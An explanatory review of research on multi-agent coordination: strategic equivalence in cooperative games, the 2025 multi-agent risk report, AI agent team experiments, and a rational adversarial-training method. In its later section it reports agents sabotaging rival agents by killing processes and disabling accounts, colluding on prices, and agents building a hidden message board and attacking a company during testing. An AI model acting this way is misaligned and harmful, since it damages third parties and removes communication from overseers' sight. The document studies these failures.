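Even when a task is clear, an agent may need to know how its partner will approach it. A driver needs to know which side of the road other people use, but not where they are going. In *Who Needs to Know?*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023) found a way to identify exactly what an agent needs to know about its partner. They call two partner policies *strategically equivalent* if an agent has the same set of best responses to both. Equivalent policies form a class, and an agent that knows its partner's class knows enough to play optimally.

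In one of their games, player X chooses A or B and player Y chooses C, D or E. Both players receive the payoff shown:

| | Y plays C | Y plays D | Y plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X plays A** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **X plays B** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If Y plays D with probability *d*, then X earns 1 − *d* on average by playing A and *d* by playing B. X should play A if *d* is below ½ and B if it is above ½, and can play either if it is exactly ½. So Y's infinitely many mixed policies fall into three classes. X gains nothing by knowing how Y divides the rest of the time between C and E.

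The boundary between classes can matter very little in practice. If *d* is 0.51, B is the only best response, but A earns 0.49 instead of 0.51. If *d* is 1, A earns nothing. The classes show which facts can affect the best choice, but not how much X loses by choosing wrongly. The team leaves approximate best responses to future work.

For games with several steps, the algorithm works backwards from the end. At the last step, it groups the partner's possible actions by the agent's best responses and the payoff they bring. It then moves back one step and combines each possible partner action with each way the game could continue. For each combination, it adds the immediate reward to the value of the continuation, finds the agent's best actions, and groups the results again. The grouping has to include payoffs because an agent can't choose well at an earlier step without knowing what its later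 positions are worth.

The algorithm stores the groups as points in a graph, with links to the groups that can follow. This can save a lot of space. Suppose X and Y play the game above ten times, and Y fixes all ten moves in advance. Y has 59,049 possible sequences of moves, but C and E are interchangeable in every round, so there are only 1,024 classes. If the algorithm merges groups that have the same best action and value, the graph needs 20 points, two for each round.

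Lauffer and colleagues applied this to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game that researchers often use to test coordination. They analysed small kitchens with two cooks over 7 to 11 time steps:

| Kitchen | Classes | What a cook needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Locked In | 2 | Who fetches the onion and who fetches the tomato |
| Schelling | 2 | Who takes the useful central tile first |
| Cramped | 2 | Who collects the onions first |
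| Coordination Ring | 1 | Nothing |
| Locked In, with the view blocked | 6 | Who fetches which vegetable, and when the tomato goes in |

The team was surprised to find that the cooks in Coordination Ring don't need to agree on a plan. They can walk around a central island in different ways, use different pots and fetch different vegetables, but each cook can watch the other and adapt. When cooks in Locked In can't see each other, they have to settle the timing in advance, because the onion must go into the pot exactly one step after the tomato. There are two ways to divide the vegetables and three possible times, which makes six classes.

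The team suggests this is why earlier agents could cooperate fairly well with people in Overcooked without training on human data. Cooks who can see each other rarely need a prior agreement, so the game is a fairly easy test of zero-shot coordination. That seems plausible, though the evidence comes from a handful of kitchens and very short games. "Nothing" also has a narrow meaning here, because for Coordination Ring the team considered only partners who play their part in an equilibrium from every position in the game. This excludes a cook who stands in the corridor and refuses to move, as a real person or a badly trained agent might.

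The algorithms also handle only games with a finite number of steps. They are much faster than listing every policy, but the number of possible histories still grows quickly. They consider only pure policies, which never choose at random. The theory covers mixed policies too, but these can produce far more classes. If two players each have ten actions and score only when they match, there are 1,023 classes, one for every non-empty set of actions.

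Finally, the definition of equivalence works for any game, but the algorithms require common payoffs. They therefore don't cover situations like the one the rangers face, where the poacher benefits if the rangers put him in the wrong class. A cook who shares your goal has no such reason to mislead you about who will fetch the onion.

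## Miscoordination: the 2025 risk report and a method for training with unfamiliar partners

Agents that share a goal can still fail to work together, which Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call *miscoordination*. Their report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, surveys the dangers of interactions between advanced AI systems and describes two other kinds of failure. *Conflict* is any outcome that is not Pareto-efficient among agents with partly shared goals. Welfare Diplomacy tests for this kind of failure. *Collusion* is cooperation that people don't want, such as between competing sellers. Seven risk factors can lead to these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and weaknesses in multi-agent security.

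Lauffer is one of the report's 44 authors, though according to a note on authorship, not every author necessarily endorses every claim. Hammond and colleagues list him among the minor contributors and say he contributed to Section 2.1, on miscoordination, which Jakob Foerster led. Lauffer writes on his CV that he led core technical sections on coordination.

### How agents with the same goal fail

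Section 2.1 covers agents with identical preferences over outcomes. Two members of a relay team fit this description if they care only about the team's result, but two runners who both want the gold medal don't, because only one of them can have it. People rarely share a goal so completely, but someone who assigns several AI agents to one task can give them exactly the same goal. Hammond and colleagues think this is perhaps the most likely way for agents to end up with identical preferences.

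*Incompatible strategies* are one cause of miscoordination. A designer can prepare an agent for a two-player zero-sum game without knowing the opponent, because an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does. When Ann is fleeing a police officer, for example, tossing a coin gives her an even chance of escape against any officer. In the original road game, "keep left" doesn't provide such a guarantee, as the example of the two separately trained drivers showed.

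Agents can often overcome this problem by learning, but learning is harder when they can't tell whose action caused a result, a difficulty called *credit assignment*. Suppose Ann keeps left, Bob keeps right and they crash. If each blames their own choice, they both switch sides and crash again.

*Limited interactions* can also give agents too little experience of each other to learn from. They then need another way to exchange information, such as messages or a shared signal like a traffic light.

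Communication is the most obvious remedy. One agent can announce what it will do and the others can adjust their plans, since nobody gains by lying. But the agents have to notice that they need to coordinate and use the same words for the same actions, which is harder if their designers gave them different tools. Where communication is too slow or takes too many resources, agents can rely on conventions. Designers can choose these in advance or let them emerge, though separate groups may then develop incompatible ones. Agents can also try to predict each other, which Hammond and colleagues suggest may be easier for AI systems built on the same underlying model.

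### The blocked ambulance

Sumeet Motwani contributed an experiment in which two cars on a two-lane road have to make way for an ambulance behind them. A GPT-3.5 model controlled each car. One had extra training on US rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which in the experiment required them to pull over to the left. GPT-4 Vision turned each simulated scene into a written description, and each driving model then chose a move, such as changing lanes or keeping its speed. A run counted as a failure if conflicting moves blocked the ambulance. The pair with extra training failed in 31 of 40 runs, while a pair of ordinary GPT-3.5 models failed in 2 of 40.

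That difference is far too large to be luck, but the experiment nearly guarantees it by training two models on opposite rules and then having them meet. The report also gives no figures for a control pair trained on the *same* rules, so some of the failures could have come from the extra training making the models worse drivers in general. Real cars would normally have location data showing which country they were in. Hammond and colleagues caution that the test may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous control. The test can't show how often such failures would happen on a road, but it does show that two models that each follow a sensible rule can fail together, and that these two seldom compensated for the mismatch.

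### Do more capable models coordinate better?

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where the agents' own goals are at odds with the outcome people want, so more capable agents may make things worse.

When the report came out in February 2025, groups of advanced AI agents were "still relatively rare", but groups with a single owner no longer are. OpenAI and Anthropic both now sell systems in which a lead agent can delegate parts of a task to other agents, according to Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026). In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line program that can compile the Linux kernel, at a cost of $20,000. But when Vals AI compared teams with single agents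 on a coding benchmark, teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of four comparisons.

The largest of these teams provides some support for the report's optimism. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, which presents a computer-checked proof that dozens of agents wrote in 11 days. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded once a platform showed them which statements still needed proof. Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported a second run without that platform or a researcher directing the work. One lead agent and 999 helpers used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work. They reproduced the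 proof in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens (the units of text a model writes) as the first run.

More had changed than the model. The new team started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier proof. Zhang and colleagues also appointed a leader, a simple convention of the kind Section 2.1 recommends. A proof is unusually well suited to teamwork, because it splits into parts that a computer can check one by one.

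Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) contains a better comparison between generations of models. Teams of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building text-based fantasy games, all of which were bad. In the largest teams, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but few were merged, often because the changes conflicted. Newer models merged most of theirs, though Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did so largely by staying out of their teammates' files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with much shared work.

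In another test, groups of four agents chose between two options, with the facts they needed split among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents found the better option about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models found it 17% to 36% of the time. Even the Mythos 5 groups did worse than a single agent with all the facts, which scored close to 100%.

Anthropic also found that copies of a model tend to make the same choices. This helps when agents need to match, as when drivers keep to the same side of the road, but hurts when they need to differ. In an early version of the game-building test, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate branches of the code the same name.

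So miscoordination does seem to be shrinking, at least in teams from one developer. The evidence on conflict is less gloomy than the report's warnings. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program in three different languages, without telling them about one another. All the models tested sabotaged their rivals, for example by killing their processes or disabling their accounts. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, but 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out the others. This conflict was fairly easy to end because the agents could ask a human to sort out the contradictory instructions, an option that agents acting for people who truly disagree won't have.

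Collusion looks harder to fix. When Anthropic gave agents a private channel and had them set prices as competing sellers, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise reports that agents behaved in collusion-like ways without being instructed to, and concludes that safeguards on individual agents alone can't prevent this.

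Training agents to work together may even encourage collusion. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents set up a hidden message board and attacked the company Hugging Face during what was meant to be independent testing. Anderson writes that OpenAI believes training the agents to serve under a lead agent was an important reason they deferred to other agents. He sees the incident as confirming the report's warnings about groups of agents, but he isn't an independent judge, since he works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the report. He also notes that many details of the case remain unclear. Still, he seems right that a developer can't treat the three failures separately if training against one makes another more likely.

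### Why adversaries sabotage cooperative games

Most of the successful teams above had a common developer and a shared workspace. An agent paired with an unfamiliar partner has neither, and needs to be *robust*, meaning able to do well with partners who behave in different ways. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to train for this.

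Self-play produces robust agents in zero-sum games because each agent gains by attacking the other's weaknesses, which the other then learns to fix. In a cooperative game, exposing a partner's weakness lowers both agents' reward, so agents trained by self-play learn to avoid exposing it. *Adversarial training*, in which an adversary learns to minimise a "victim's" reward while the victim learns to maximise it, does not readily solve this because the easiest way to hurt a teammate is to stop cooperating.

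Lauffer and colleagues illustrate this with a small cooperative game. The payoffs below reproduce the behaviour they describe, and both players receive the amount shown:

| | Adversary plays C | Adversary plays D | Adversary plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Victim plays A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Victim plays B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An ordinary adversary always plays E. The victim then gets −1 whatever it does, so it learns nothing. Lauffer and colleagues call this *self-sabotage* because the adversary also acts against its own interest in the game.

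Their remedy is to require the adversary to be *rational*, which here means that its policy must be a best response to at least one policy its partner might play. They call this rationality-preserving policy optimization. In symbols, agent *i* chooses its policy πᵢ to

maximise *O*ᵢ(π₁, …, πₘ), subject to πᵢ ∈ BR(π′) for some π′

*O*ᵢ is the agent's training objective, which for an adversary is to minimize the victim's reward. BR(π′) is the set of best responses to a partner policy π′, though the real partner may play a different policy.

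E is never a best response, so the constraint rules it out. C is a best response to A, and D is a best response to B. If the victim always plays A, the adversary plays D and the victim gets 0, but now the victim can improve by playing B more often. If it always plays B, the adversary switches to C. When the victim plays A with probability *p*, it earns *p* against C and 1 − *p* against D. The lower of these is highest when *p* is ½, so the victim learns to mix A and B evenly and earns 0.5 against any rational partner.

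Ann and Bob earned the same by tossing coins. In a game with a single simultaneous move, a robust agent gives up the chance of scoring 1 for a guaranteed average of ½. The method is more useful in longer games, where an agent can watch its partner and adapt.

The definition of "rational" also has a loophole in some longer games. Suppose a cook can block the kitchen so that no soup ever gets out. The other cook then earns zero reward whatever it does, so every policy, including sabotage, is a best response to the blocker. The training method may avoid this in practice, since an agent has no reason to learn sabotage when all its choices earn the same reward, but the definition still allows it.

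### Training with manipulators

Lauffer and colleagues enforce the constraint with an algorithm called Rational Policy Gradient, which gives the adversary a training partner called a *manipulator*. The adversary learns only to maximize its own reward, mostly while playing with the manipulator. The manipulator is trained to hurt the victim, but it can do so only by changing what the adversary learns. In the game above, if the victim plays A, the manipulator plays B. The adversary learns that D is the best reply to B, and then plays D against the victim.

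Other versions of the algorithm train several agents this way, each with its own manipulator. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Make temporary copies of the agents.
2. Let each copy play with its manipulator and take one or more learning steps towards a higher reward.
3. Have the updated copies play one another, and measure how well the result meets the adversarial objective.
4. Calculate how a small change in each manipulator's behaviour would have changed what the copies learned, and so the result. Adjust the manipulators accordingly.
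5. Let the real agents take one ordinary learning step with the adjusted manipulators.

The manipulators are needed only for training, and the team discards them afterwards. Step 4 uses an existing technique, opponent shaping, to calculate how one agent's behaviour affects another's learning.

An agent trained only with its manipulator might play badly with everyone else simply because their behavior was out of distribution. A manipulator could exploit this instead of finding a real weakness. Each agent therefore also trains a little with the partners it will later face, but too much of this training cancels the manipulator's influence.

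### What the experiments found

The team tested the algorithm on small matrix games, Overcooked, simplified versions of the card game Hanabi, and STORM, a grid world where two agents collect red or green coins and earn a reward for matching colours. They compared it with self-play and several adversarial methods.

One of these methods, adversarial diversity, tries to find different ways of playing a game. It trains a set of agents to score highly in self-play but poorly with one another. CoMeDi is an earlier attempt to stop the agents from achieving this by sabotage. In a small Overcooked kitchen, the methods scored:

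| Method | Self-play | With one another |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial diversity with manipulators | 240 | 240 |

The agents in the first two rows stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partners couldn't serve anything, which makes it look as if they had found incompatible styles of cooking. The agents with manipulators found no truly incompatible styles, which fits Lauffer's earlier finding that cooks in such kitchens need to know little about each other.

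An inflexible cook can still fail there. The team took an agent that scored 240 in self-play, used a manipulator to search for a rational partner it couldn't handle, and found one that cut the score to 4.6. The agent expected both cooks to move around each other clockwise, but the new partner went counterclockwise.

In tests with unfamiliar partners, self-play agents often scored close to zero in Overcooked. Agents trained using adversarial diversity with manipulators did much better, and in one of the two roles in one kitchen, they played almost perfectly with any partner. The advantage was less clear in Hanabi, where self-play agents trained with more randomness cooperated surprisingly well with one another. Lauffer and colleagues suspect these agents had all learned similar strategies.

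The same diversity method was fragile in a version of STORM where agents can't see their partner's position. Here the team attacked finished agents with a rational adversary that looks for behaviour another agent could handle but the victim can't:

| How the victim trained | Score in training | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial diversity with manipulators | 0.98 | 0.25 |
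| Adversarial training with a manipulator | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Regret-based training with a manipulator | 0.93 | 0.84 |

Regret-based training performed best, but it uses the same objective as the attack, so its victims had in effect trained for the test. The result for adversarial training is more impressive because that method uses a different objective. The trade-off was a score of only 0.65 in training. A simpler rational attack missed the self-play agent's weakness entirely, leaving the agent with a score of 0.96, so withstanding one attack is weak evidence of robustness.

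The method also doesn't make a rational bully cooperative. Rationality rules out pointless harm, but an agent can have selfish reasons to harm another. In the mixed-motive game of chicken, a player gains by refusing to swerve if the other gives way. The adversary learned never to swerve, with or without a manipulator, and the victim learned to give way.

Lauffer and colleagues have not proved that the algorithm always arrives at rational policies. It is also slow. Adversarial diversity roughly doubled the training time, and adding manipulators roughly tripled that. The calculation in step 4 is noisy, so the agents need large batches of practice games to learn reliably.

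The paper does not test its method on language models. Its neural networks were tiny, with two layers of 64 units in most games, and each training run took at most a day on a single graphics processor. A sixfold slowdown is tolerable at that scale but would be very expensive for a large language model. The team suggests exploring forms of opponent shaping that need less computation. The ambulance problem would be a natural first test, provided each car could see the other start to move. If both had to choose at once, even a perfectly robust driver could guarantee at most a 50% chance of letting the ambulance through.
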